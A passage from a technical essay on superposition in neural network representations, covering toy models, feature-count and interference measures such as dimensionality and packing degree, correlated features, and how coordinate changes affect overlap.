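At p = 0.01 this is 0.99, well within the tolerance. A linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums and add constants, never exceeds 0.5, however sparse the features are. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition because some decoder meets the tolerance but no linear decoder does.

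Whether the features can be recovered depends on the data as well as on the directions. If each feature were present on half of all inputs, the best possible decoder would reach an R² of only 0.5. The four features would then fail the recoverability clause, although they would still be four directions in two dimensions.

Networks do learn this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model with five features and two dimensions. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network represented four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90 percent, it arranged all five as a pentagon. No activation function acts on the two-dimensional layer, so it has no neurons in their own sense of the word. Their demonstration of "more features than neurons" therefore strictly shows only more features than dimensions. Chan makes a similar point about another of their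 toy examples, which he considers closer to the residual stream than to MLP activations.

Chan also notes that a ReLU readout changes how many features a space has room for. A negative inner product causes no false reading when only one feature is present, because the ReLU replaces the negative result with zero. If we tolerate negative inner products, m dimensions have room for 2m features, namely any orthogonal basis and its negative. The four features in the plane would then be exactly as many as it has room for. This reasoning covers only false readings, since two opposite features still cancel when they occur together.

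**Three directions in a plane.** Three features 120 degrees apart are in superposition under all four meanings, although the first lies along an axis and only the other two are spread across both axes. If only the first feature is present, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns this into 1, 0 and 0. The same steps exactly recover any input with one feature.

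When two features are present, the ReLU decoder outputs 0.5 for each instead of 1. When all three are present at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one. If each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, all three occur together on one input in a million, and the ReLU decoder achieves an R² of about 0.995, compared with two thirds for the best linear decoder.

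The pair of features at 60 degrees overlaps but doesn't meet either counting definition of superposition. The space has three dimensions for two features, and the Gram matrix is invertible. But the inner product of the two directions is 0.5, so reading the first feature along its own direction also picks up half the value of the second.

A linear decoder can remove this interference exactly. The activation is (f_1 + 0.5 f_2, 0.87 f_2, 0), so dividing the second coordinate by 0.87 gives f_2, and subtracting half of f_2 from the first coordinate gives f_1. The decoder's R² is 1 however often the features occur together. Prieto and colleagues call this kind of overlap linear superposition.

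Strictly, their definition does not cover two features alone in three dimensions, because it assumes fewer dimensions than features (m < n). But that assumption concerns all the features in the space, whereas the two clauses can apply to a smaller set. Suppose we add two features with the directions (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The space now has four features in three dimensions, so the definition applies, and the 60-degree pair satisfies both clauses. The new features are orthogonal to the plane containing the pair, so they neither overlap the pair nor use either of its two dimensions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a set can meet their definition with no more features than dimensions, and they use a separate measure to identify layers that recover more features than they have dimensions.

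### When interference helps

The features in the test cases are independent, so interference is at best harmless. Prieto and colleagues argue that interference can be useful when features are correlated. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value. If both have the direction 0.71 in a one-dimensional space, the activation is 1.41 when both features have the value 1, and reading it along either feature's direction gives 1. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature.

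Both counts give two features in one dimension, and the overlap definition also puts them in superposition. But a linear decoder recovers both features perfectly, so the usual account of superposition, in which a network tolerates errors, doesn't fit. One could object that two properties that never differ are a single feature, but that depends on what counts as a feature, not on geometry.

Correlations in real data are weaker, but Prieto and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks. They built a dataset from Wikipedia text by recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage, then trained a network to compress these records and reconstruct them. In a version with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle when projected onto their two main axes of variation. Words for seasons and holidays lay near the matching months, so when "December"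 appeared in a passage, it helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues found that the number of dimensions affects which kind of overlap a network learns. They trained a ReLU network on twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle that reflected the correlations. With six to ten, the network arranged the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction, so none overlapped.

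### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The rotated pair is the simplest example of polysemantic neurons without superposition. Chan gives three broader reasons why a neuron might respond to several features even when the layer has more than enough dimensions for its features.

Chan's main example is a set of orthogonal features that do not follow the neuron axes. The activation function somewhat favors aligning features with neurons, but training may not reach the aligned solution. Chan trained small networks on problems that he knew had a perfect aligned solution, such as taking the absolute value of each number in a sparse list. Many networks stopped at a low but non-zero error. Wider networks reached zero error, but their neurons were still polysemantic. Sparsity may make this worse, because there is little pressure during training to separate features that rarely occur together.

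Correlations in the data can have the same effect. If two properties usually occur together, one neuron may represent a weighted mixture of both. Chan doubts that this explains the most striking polysemantic neurons in language models, whose features seem unrelated.

Mixing features can be part of the computation itself. The network introduced earlier multiplies p and q by using p + q and p − q. In the space of these two sums, p has the direction (1, 1) and q has the direction (1, −1). These are the rotated pair from before, except that the vectors are longer and one is reversed. Chan found that four-neuron networks trained on this problem reached qualitatively similar solutions from different random starts. He concedes that one could call p + q and p − q the natural features, in which case the neurons look polysemantic only to someone looking for the wrong features.

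Chan's second reason is that a network may represent features non-linearly. In a simple example from Nanda's glossary, an activation of 0.4 stands for one feature, 0.6 for another and 1.0 for a third. A neuron using this code would respond to three unrelated features. But no feature would have a direction along which the activation scales with the feature's value, so there would be no matrix W, and neither the Gram matrix nor the interference clause would apply.

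The third possibility is that the network has no meaningful features. Theorists have constructed networks that memorise arbitrary labels by storing them in the binary digits of a number and extracting one digit at a time. A neuron in such a network may fire on inputs that share only a digit. Chan considers the published constructions too contrived for training to produce, partly because they need more numerical precision than practical networks have. He leaves open whether networks do something similar when they memorise large amounts of unstructured data.

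Chan had no demonstration from a real model, but Bricken and colleagues had already run experiments that come close to one. They tried to prevent superposition by training with sparse activations, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons remained polysemantic.

They explain the result with a single neuron that either fires or does not. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise gives each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3. Its average loss, the standard penalty for assigning low probability to the correct token, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between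 two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, which fires for both A and B.

This arrangement of four features in one neuron fails the recoverability clause at any strict tolerance. The neuron's output does not distinguish A from B, or C from D, and the best estimate of A from that output has an R² of one third. The count definitions rule out superposition here only if we first agree that the neuron does not represent A and B separately. Someone who counted the features in the data instead might object that four features in one neuron is superposition by definition.

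The difference matters for methods said to undo superposition. A rotation can realign the rotated pair with the two axes, but no rotation can give three features in a plane an axis each. Chan observes that researchers working on disentangled representations, who try to separate the underlying factors in data, almost always assume fewer factors than dimensions. Their methods may realign features without undoing superposition.

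### Bottleneck and neuron superposition

Even when counting dimensions clearly shows whether superposition is present, its consequences may differ between parts of a transformer. In his glossary, Nanda defines superposition in terms of dimensions and then divides it into two kinds, using names he coined.

Bottleneck superposition occurs in a space that receives information from a larger space and passes it on to a larger space, with no activation function in between. The residual stream is the main example, since the layers around it together have far more dimensions. The keys, queries and values, the shorter vectors that attention uses to compare tokens and move information between them, are also bottlenecks. Nanda finds superposition in such spaces unsurprising because the vocabulary alone has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions (50,000 to 768 in his example), as is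 also true in Apertus.

Neuron superposition occurs when an MLP hidden layer represents more features than it has neurons. Nanda associates bottleneck superposition with storage and neuron superposition with computation, because the hidden layer must apply its n_neurons activation functions to more than n_neurons features. Neuron superposition always makes some neurons polysemantic. The glossary does not call a bottleneck's coordinates polysemantic, because the bottleneck has no privileged basis.

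The activation function makes shared neurons harder to use. Suppose a bottleneck coordinate has the value f_1 − f_2. Raising f_1 by 1 raises the coordinate by 1, whatever the value of f_2. If a ReLU neuron receives the same sum, the effect of f_1 on its output depends on f_2. With f_2 = 0, raising f_1 from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. With f_2 = 3, the output is 0 in both cases.

Nanda suspects that neuron superposition is harder for this reason, but calls it an open question whether models find it harder in practice. A 2024 result by Adler and Shavit, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, gives some theoretical support. It concerns networks that compute many yes-or-no features from sparse inputs. The number of dimensions needed to store n such features grows only logarithmically with n. But for the families of tasks Adler and Shavit studied, and under their assumptions about depth and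 parameters, a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. A residual stream could therefore store far more features than an MLP hidden layer of the same width could compute.

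## Measuring superposition by feature count and interference

The dimension-count and overlap definitions of superposition give the same result for any choice of axes, as do several measures of how much superposition a space contains. All of them depend on the feature directions only through their lengths and inner products, which the Gram matrix W^T W determines.

Suppose we turn every feature direction by the same rotation O, so that W becomes OW. Since O^T O is the identity,

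(OW)^T (OW) = W^T O^T O W = W^T W

The three directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are 120 degrees apart, and any two of them have an inner product of −0.5. A quarter turn changes the coordinates to (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), but the inner products are still −0.5. Conversely, two matrices of the same size with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the only information missing from the Gram matrix is the choice of axes.

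### A toy model without neurons

The main toy model of Elhage and colleagues has no privileged basis in its hidden layer. Its input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W compresses them into m numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix reads them back:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

The bias b has one entry per feature. The ReLU acts only on the output, whose coordinates are the features, and not on the hidden layer h. A later variant adds a ReLU to the hidden layer, which creates neurons. Substituting h = Wx into the output equation gives x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b), so the network's behaviour depends on W only through the Gram matrix W^T W.

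Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by an importance I_i. As before, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

In one set of runs, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and five dimensions, and made each feature 30 percent less important than the one before. With dense features, the network stored the five most important features in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. For each dropped feature, it always output that feature's average value, which it stored in the bias.

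As the features became sparser, the network added more of them in opposite pairs. The less important features began to share dimensions first, while the most important kept their own. At the highest sparsities, every feature shared dimensions and some inner products were positive. The biases became negative to cancel the resulting small false readings. Runs with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same results.

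Without the ReLU on the output, the network stores only the five most important features, however sparse the data are. The reason is visible in the expected loss. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and no bias, it is

Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_i (w_i · w_j)²

where |w_i| is the length of w_i. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference.

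If a network has one dimension for two equally important features, keeping one and dropping the other gives a loss of 1. Storing them as 1 and −1 gives a loss of 2, all of it from the second sum. Shorter vectors can't improve on keeping one feature, because with squared lengths u and v the loss is 1 + (1 − u − v)², which is never below 1.

This conclusion still holds if the decoder has its own readout directions, separate from W. Shi and colleagues show that when n features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, any linear decoder leaves a total squared error of at least n − m. Storing m features orthogonally and dropping the others reaches this minimum, so no overlapping arrangement can have a lower error.

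The output ReLU makes overlap worthwhile by removing negative false readings, so two opposite features interfere only when both are active. If each is zero 90 percent of the time, both are active on 1 percent of inputs. Dropping one feature instead would cause errors on the 10 percent of inputs where that feature is active.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks switch abruptly between these strategies. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance, always with two features and one dimension. The networks either ignored the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension. Shi and colleagues describe a fourth outcome, which Tom McGrath found by calculating the loss exactly for a version without biases. When sparsity is low and both features are important, their weights can both settle near 0.71 with the same sign,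 so the hidden layer holds only the sum of the two features.

### Counting features by the lengths of their directions

In these networks, a feature's direction has a length close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives a rough count of represented features. This total is the squared Frobenius norm of W:

||W||_F² = |w_1|² + |w_2|² + … + |w_n|²

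The squared Frobenius norm, ||W||_F², is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Four unit-length features, pointing in the positive and negative directions along two axes, give a squared norm of 4. Dividing the number of dimensions, m, by the squared norm gives the dimensions per feature, m/||W||_F², which is 2/4 = 1/2 here.

Elhage and colleagues used this ratio in a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The ratio was 1 for dense features and fell as sparsity increased, but it stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. At that value, the network represents about 60 features, in pairs that point in opposite directions. The total number of features made little difference as long as it was much larger than 30, and doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned.

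The norm is a sum of squared lengths, so it can differ from the number of features represented. When all 400 features are dense and equally important, nothing distinguishes one feature from a mixture of several, and the network keeps an arbitrary 30-dimensional part of the data. The norm is then 30, but it may come from 400 short directions with an average squared length of 0.075.

The norm can also overestimate the number of features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the same kind of network on 160 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature zero 99 percent of the time. The feature directions had an average squared length of 1.40, so the norm would give a count of about 224 instead of 160. Directions can grow longer than 1 to make up for negative biases, which reduce true readings along with false ones.

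Checking the length of each feature's direction as well is therefore safer. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) measured superposition by ||W||_F²/m, but separately counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. The networks had 20 dimensions for 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. Training on inputs altered to increase the error made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. A lower norm alone would not have shown whether the network had dropped features or shortened all of its directions.

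### How much of a dimension each feature gets

An average of half a dimension per feature could mean that every feature has half, or that some have a whole dimension and others very little. To tell these cases apart, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i, and the denominator adds up how far every feature extends along feature i's direction. A feature orthogonal to all the others has D_i = 1.

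For two opposite features of length 1, the denominator is 1 + (−1)² = 2, so each has a dimensionality of 1/2. In the triangle, each feature has an inner product of −0.5 with each of the other two. The denominator is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so each has a dimensionality of 2/3.

In the pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant features at 144 degrees. The inner products are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension.

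| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Denominator | D_i | Sum of all D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal pair | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5/2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Pair at 60 degrees | 2 | 2 | 5/4 | 4/5 | 8/5 |

In every row but the last, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. This always happens when W W^T is a multiple of the identity, say W W^T = cI. The denominator of D_i is then

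Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)² = ŵ_i^T W W^T ŵ_i = c

for every feature, because ŵ_i has length 1. So D_i = |w_i|²/c, and the dimensionalities add up to ||W||_F²/c. But ||W||_F² is also the sum of the diagonal entries of W W^T, which is cm. The total is therefore cm/c = m.

Mathematicians call such a set of directions a tight frame, meaning that it covers the space evenly. If all n directions also have length 1, each D_i is m/n.

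The total can equal m without a tight frame. Place a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair at right angles to it. These five features have a total dimensionality of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, although the third axis is more crowded than the plane. The total reaches 3 because each group is evenly spread within its own part of the space. Without such an arrangement, the total is smaller than m. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that it can never exceed m. The pair at 60 degrees falls short because its features overlap even though their plane has room for both.

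When Elhage and colleagues calculated D_i for each feature in the 400-feature networks, the values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. Features arranged as a tetrahedron have a value of 3/4, those in a triangle 2/3, those in an opposite pair 1/2, and those in a pentagon 2/5. The value 3/8 corresponds to eight features in three dimensions, arranged as a cube with one face twisted. Features that the network had not learned have a value of 0. The triangle combined with an opposite pair also appeared, but its features had separate values of 2/3 and 1/2 rather than an average of 3/5. Elhage and colleagues warn that such regular shapes may be partly an artefact of the toy model.

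Some evidence supports that warning. Scherlis and colleagues studied a network with a different task, adding up the squares of its features with different weights, and found one large group of overlapping features instead of many small shapes. They call its hidden coordinates neurons because the network squares each one. But the network then adds these squares with equal weight, so its output depends only on the length of Wx and stays the same when W is rotated. By the symmetry test, this network has no privileged basis either.

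They also worked out that important features in this network get a whole dimension, unimportant ones get none, and those in between share. Features share only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so such features share only if p is below a third. At p = 0.01, the kurtosis is 100, and the most important shared feature can matter up to 49.5 times as much as the least important shared one.

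### Can dimensionality detect dropped features?

Bal reports that D_i can be 1 for a feature the network has dropped, the same as for a feature with its own dimension. Bal's example has three features in two dimensions, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001). The third is so short that the network has in effect dropped it, but Bal calculates its dimensionality as 1.

However, the formula in Bal's paper uses w_i in the denominator where the original uses the unit vector ŵ_i. With Bal's formula, the numerator for the third feature is 2 × 10⁻¹² and the denominator is almost exactly the same, so D_3 is approximately 1. With the unit vector (0.71, 0.71), the denominator is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and D_3 is 2 × 10⁻¹², so the original measure does detect this dropped feature. The two formulas agree when all directions have length 1, as they do in Bal's other test cases (an orthogonal set and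 an opposite pair), so those cases could not reveal the difference.

A direction that is exactly orthogonal to all the others has dimensionality D_i = 1, however short it is. This can happen when the space has an unused dimension. Otherwise, a short direction will overlap with longer ones, and as Scherlis and colleagues note, its dimensionality will in practice be close to zero.

The missing normalisation probably affects one of Bal's findings. In the network with 160 features and 20 dimensions, every feature had a reported D_i of about 0.08, below Bal's threshold of 0.1 for counting a feature as represented. Because the directions were long, Bal concluded that the network was using a third strategy, "diffuse sharing", in addition to whole dimensions and ordinary superposition.

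If the 0.08 came from the printed formula, multiplying it by the average squared length of 1.40 corrects it to about 0.11. The corrected value is above the cutoff and close to 20/160 = 0.125, the highest value that 160 equal features can have in 20 dimensions. The network would then be in superposition, with eight features per dimension spread almost as evenly as possible. Bal mentions an automated test that requires a value of 1 for the tiny feature, so the code presumably uses the printed formula too.

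### The least possible overlap

For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the squared overlaps have a minimum total:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

The proof uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. They add up to n, because every diagonal entry is 1, and at most m of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least n²/m, with equality when m of them equal n/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, so subtracting n for the diagonal gives the bound. A set of directions reaches the bound exactly when the set is a tight frame. For the pentagon the bound is 7.5, and each of the five features contributes 1.5.

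The largest overlap must be at least as big as the average one. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

max |w_i · w_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The triangle reaches this bound of 0.5. The pentagon does not, since its bound is 0.61 and its largest overlap is 0.81.

In high dimensions the bound is very small. The first Apertus models have 131,072 tokens, and the smaller model has 4,096 dimensions. If every token had a direction of length 1, the bound would be

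√(126,976 / (4,096 × 131,071)) ≈ 0.015

So 32 directions per dimension need not force any two to overlap by much more than 1.5 percent. Adding more directions barely raises the bound, which never exceeds 1/√m, or 0.0156 here.

Small overlaps can add up to a large error when many features are active at once. If a feature and 100 others are active with value 1, and the others' overlaps with it are about 0.015 with random signs, the typical error in reading that feature is 0.15. With 10,000 others active, the error would be 1.5, which is larger than the feature's own value. The Gram matrix is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the features are usable.

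### Why the decoder matters

The smallest example of this problem is two yes-or-no features stored in one dimension as 1 and −1, so that h = f_1 − f_2. If each feature is present independently with probability p, both have D_i = 1/2, whatever p is.

A linear decoder's R² cannot exceed 1/2, however rare the features are. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f_1 and h, which is 1/2 because both features contribute equally to h, giving it twice the variance of f_1.

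The ReLU decoder from the earlier test cases fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Dividing this error by the variance of f_1, p(1 − p), and subtracting the result from 1 gives the same R² as before, 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. So, as Shi and colleagues point out, a poor score from a linear probe does not mean that a feature is absent.

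The linear decoder's R² equals D_i because, as Scherlis and colleagues show, D_i (which they call capacity) is the squared correlation between a feature's true value and its reading along its own direction, assuming independent features with equal variance. D_i therefore measures how well a very simple decoder performs, and other decoders can do better. For the pair at 60 degrees, D_i is 0.8, but a linear decoder with different readout directions recovers both features perfectly.

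For the pentagon, the error depends heavily on which linear decoder is used. With five uncorrelated features of mean 0 and variance 1, reading each feature along its own direction without rescaling gives a total squared error of 7.5, which is worse than the 5 from always guessing the average. Multiplying the readings by 2/5 reduces the error to 3, which is n − m, the minimum for a linear decoder.

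More powerful decoders need fewer dimensions. Shi and colleagues compare results for inputs with at most k active features out of n. For a single linear map to recover every feature to a fixed accuracy, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with each activation needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions, provided the feature directions are suitable, as random directions usually are. No decoder can distinguish inputs that W maps to the same activation, such as an input with all three features of a triangle active and one with none of them active.

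### Packing degree and superposition benefit

Shi and colleagues propose two measures that include the decoder. The packing degree is the largest number of features that satisfy both clauses of the overlap definition at once, divided by the number of dimensions:

κ = (1/m) × (size of the largest set that is in superposition)

To calculate the packing degree, we have to state the tolerance ε, the distribution of the features and the class of decoders we allow. For the two features in one dimension, with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the packing degree is 2 if we allow all decoders. It is 0 if we allow only linear decoders, because neither feature reaches the required R² of 0.95.

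A packing degree above 1 shows that a space has more readable features than dimensions, but a value of 1 or less doesn't rule this out. Orthogonal features have a packing degree of 0, even when all are perfectly readable, because they don't satisfy the interference clause. If we add a feature at right angles to a triangle, the space has four readable features in three dimensions, but only the triangle's three features count, so the packing degree is 1. This undercount matters less in a trained network, where few directions are likely to be exactly orthogonal to all the others.

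The superposition benefit measures whether overlap improves reconstruction. It is the smallest total squared error achievable with orthogonal feature directions minus the smallest achievable with W. Both errors are computed with the best decoder of the chosen class. The orthogonal arrangement can have at most m features, so it leaves out the rest.

In the two-feature example with p = 0.01, the orthogonal arrangement stores one feature and replaces the other with its average, which gives an error of p(1 − p) = 0.0099. The opposite pair, with the best possible decoder, has an error of about 0.0002. The benefit is therefore 0.0097, or 98 percent of the orthogonal arrangement's error. With linear decoders both arrangements have an error of 0.0099, so the benefit is exactly zero. It is also zero for any decoder at p = 0.5, where the ambiguity of h = 0 adds as much error as dropping a feature.

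### Correlated features

Measures based on the Gram matrix alone are harder to interpret when features are correlated, because they treat all overlaps alike. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set were always active together. The network made the directions within each set almost orthogonal and let the two sets overlap. It had twice as many features as dimensions, but inputs that activated only one set caused very little interference.

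The sign of an overlap also matters, but D_i ignores it because the formula squares every inner product. Two features that always have the same value can share one dimension as 0.71 and 0.71, and a linear decoder still reads both perfectly. If we store them as 0.71 and −0.71 instead, they always cancel and no decoder can recover either, yet D_i is 1/2 in both cases.

Prieto and colleagues make the helpful kind of overlap the centre of their account. It is what allows linear superposition, where a linear decoder is enough, when there are more features than dimensions. For independent features that outnumber the dimensions, a linear decoder must leave some of them poorly reconstructed. Correlations relax this limit. If the features' values vary in only m independent ways, a linear network with m dimensions can reconstruct all n of them exactly. The reading of feature i along its own direction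 is

|w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j

and the second term, the interference, then equals (1 − |w_i|²) f_i. It supplies exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own short direction leaves out.

Their main finding is that networks with a ReLU also learn this solution when the data allow it. In the network trained on word occurrences in Wikipedia passages, the months formed a circle and no two month directions were orthogonal. A linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so they were in linear superposition.

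The same network can use both kinds. In a version with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. They used a threshold of 0.5, much looser than the tolerance in the examples above. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 in real passages but close to zero when the network received each word alone. In 81 percent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. In similar passages without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

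Linear superposition was more common when the network had few dimensions or when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In their explanation, a network that filters out interference with a ReLU needs directions of length close to 1, so its squared Frobenius norm is about n. A network that relies on correlations can work with a squared norm of m, and weight decay favours the smaller norm.

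This also limits the norm's usefulness as a feature count. If a network with 1,000 dimensions reconstructed 10,000 correlated words this way, its squared norm would be 1,000. That would give one dimension per feature, the same as for 1,000 orthogonal features, even though a linear decoder could read all 10,000 words.

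## The inner product behind "overlap"

Rotating every feature direction leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, but we can change coordinates in other ways too. We can stretch the axes by different amounts or slant them against each other. Any linear change that we can undo amounts to multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix A, which turns the Gram matrix into

(AW)^T (AW) = W^T A^T A W

Applying an invertible matrix A to the feature directions in the columns of W changes their matrix of inner products from W^T W to W^T A^T A W. These matrices differ for some feature directions unless A is a rotation or reflection. The overlap definition therefore needs an inner product to measure lengths and angles, but it doesn't need axes. Applying A and then using the usual inner product gives the same numbers as using the inner product u^T G v, with G = A^T A, on the original vectors.

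### Making overlapping directions orthogonal

The earlier test cases included two directions 60 degrees apart, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). If A sends each vector (a, b) to (a − 0.58b, 1.15b), the first direction stays where it is and the second moves to (0, 1), so their inner product falls from 0.5 to 0. When the features have the values 2 and 1, A changes the activation from (2.5, 0.87) to (2, 1). The new coordinates are the feature values because A does the same arithmetic as the linear decoder that separated these features earlier.

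The same trick works for any n feature directions that are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires n to be at most m. We can add m − n vectors to complete a basis and make all m vectors the columns of a square matrix B. Since B is invertible, we can choose A = B⁻¹. Then AB is the identity matrix, so A sends the first feature direction to (1, 0, …, 0), the second to (0, 1, 0, …, 0), and so on. Every feature now has its own axis, so all the overlaps are zero.

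If there are more features than dimensions, no invertible map can make them all mutually orthogonal. The map sends an m-dimensional space to an m-dimensional space, which has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Changing coordinates can change whether features are orthogonal, but not whether there are more features than dimensions.

Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, and they still do after any linear map. Orthogonal directions never sum to zero, so no linear map can make these three orthogonal, even in a three-dimensional space. The formal test in *Toy Models of Superposition* is whether the Gram matrix is non-invertible, which happens exactly when no inner product makes the directions orthogonal. Computing the Gram matrix requires choosing an inner product, but the choice doesn't affect the result of the test.

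A change of coordinates A doesn't affect the recoverability clause of the overlap definition, because that clause compares a decoder's estimates with the true feature values, and a decoder can always undo A first. But it can change whether a set of features passes the interference clause, even when there are more features than dimensions. When we added a fourth feature at right angles to the triangle, the set of four failed the clause. If we slant the fourth direction towards the triangle's plane, it overlaps the others and all four pass. The packing degree rises from 1 to 4/3, although no feature has become easier or harder to read. The superposition benefit stays the same because it compares only the best achievable errors.

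### Invertible maps in trained networks

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) took two trained networks and, in each, multiplied the activations of a hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the weights of the linear classifier after it by the inverse. The two changes cancel, so the network's function should stay the same while the angles between activations change.

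The first network was a two-layer perceptron that classified handwritten digits. Its predictions were identical before and after the change, and its output scores changed by at most 0.000015. The cosine similarity between two activations, which is their inner product after rescaling both to length 1, changed by 0.133 on average. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the predictions were again identical, and the cosine similarity changed by 0.050 on average.

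Cain also listed each input's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, before and after the change. In each network, the inputs on both lists made up, on average, 72 percent of all the inputs on either list. Cain describes this as roughly 28 percent of neighbours changing. But two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 entries, so only about 1.6 of the ten neighbours, or 16 percent, changed.

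The size of these effects depends on the matrix. Cain varied its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a ratio of 1, the matrix was a rotation and the cosines did not change. At 20, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37 percent of the CIFAR-10 inputs. The experiments show that the angles can change without affecting predictions, but the size of the changes reflects Cain's choice of matrices more than the networks themselves.

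Both networks are small, and in both the map acts just before a plain linear classifier, with no normalisation in between. Cain acknowledges that normalisation layers and residual connections may restrict the choice of coordinates in larger transformers. As we have seen, they do restrict it in the residual stream, so Cain's result does not directly apply there.

### Reading vectors and writing vectors

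So far we have compared feature directions with each other. But interference arises when some later part of the network reads a feature, and the vector it reads with need not be the vector that wrote the feature. Call the reading vector v_i. Shi and colleagues split a linear reading of the activation h into two parts:

v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) f_j

The first part is the signal and the second is the interference. If the reading vectors are the columns of a matrix V, then V^T W contains all the products in this formula. It equals the Gram matrix when V = W.

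The main toy model of Elhage and colleagues has V = W by design, which ties interference to the usual inner product. A transformer has separate weights for reading from the residual stream and writing to it, so the two sets of vectors need not match.

When we multiply activations by A, the writing vectors become AW. To give the same readings as before, the reading vectors must become (A⁻¹)^T V. The matrix of products does not change:

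((A⁻¹)^T V)^T (AW) = V^T A⁻¹ A W = V^T W

Suppose a network reads each feature in the 60-degree pair along that feature's own direction. Each reading then picks up half of the other feature. After the map that made the pair orthogonal, the writing vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the reading vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Each reading still picks up half of the other feature, even though the feature directions no longer overlap. If the network instead read the original pair with (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15), there would be no interference in either set of coordinates, although the original directions overlap.

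If there are more features than dimensions (n > m), V^T W cannot be the identity matrix, because its rank is at most m and the n-by-n identity has rank n. A linear reader therefore can't recover every possible combination of feature values, whatever inner product we choose. This is the part of the usual interference argument that holds in every coordinate system.

The drawback of V^T W is that we have to know the reading vectors. Two later layers may read the same feature with different vectors, so the amount of interference may depend on which layer is reading. The Gram matrix avoids this complication only by assuming that every layer reads feature i with w_i.

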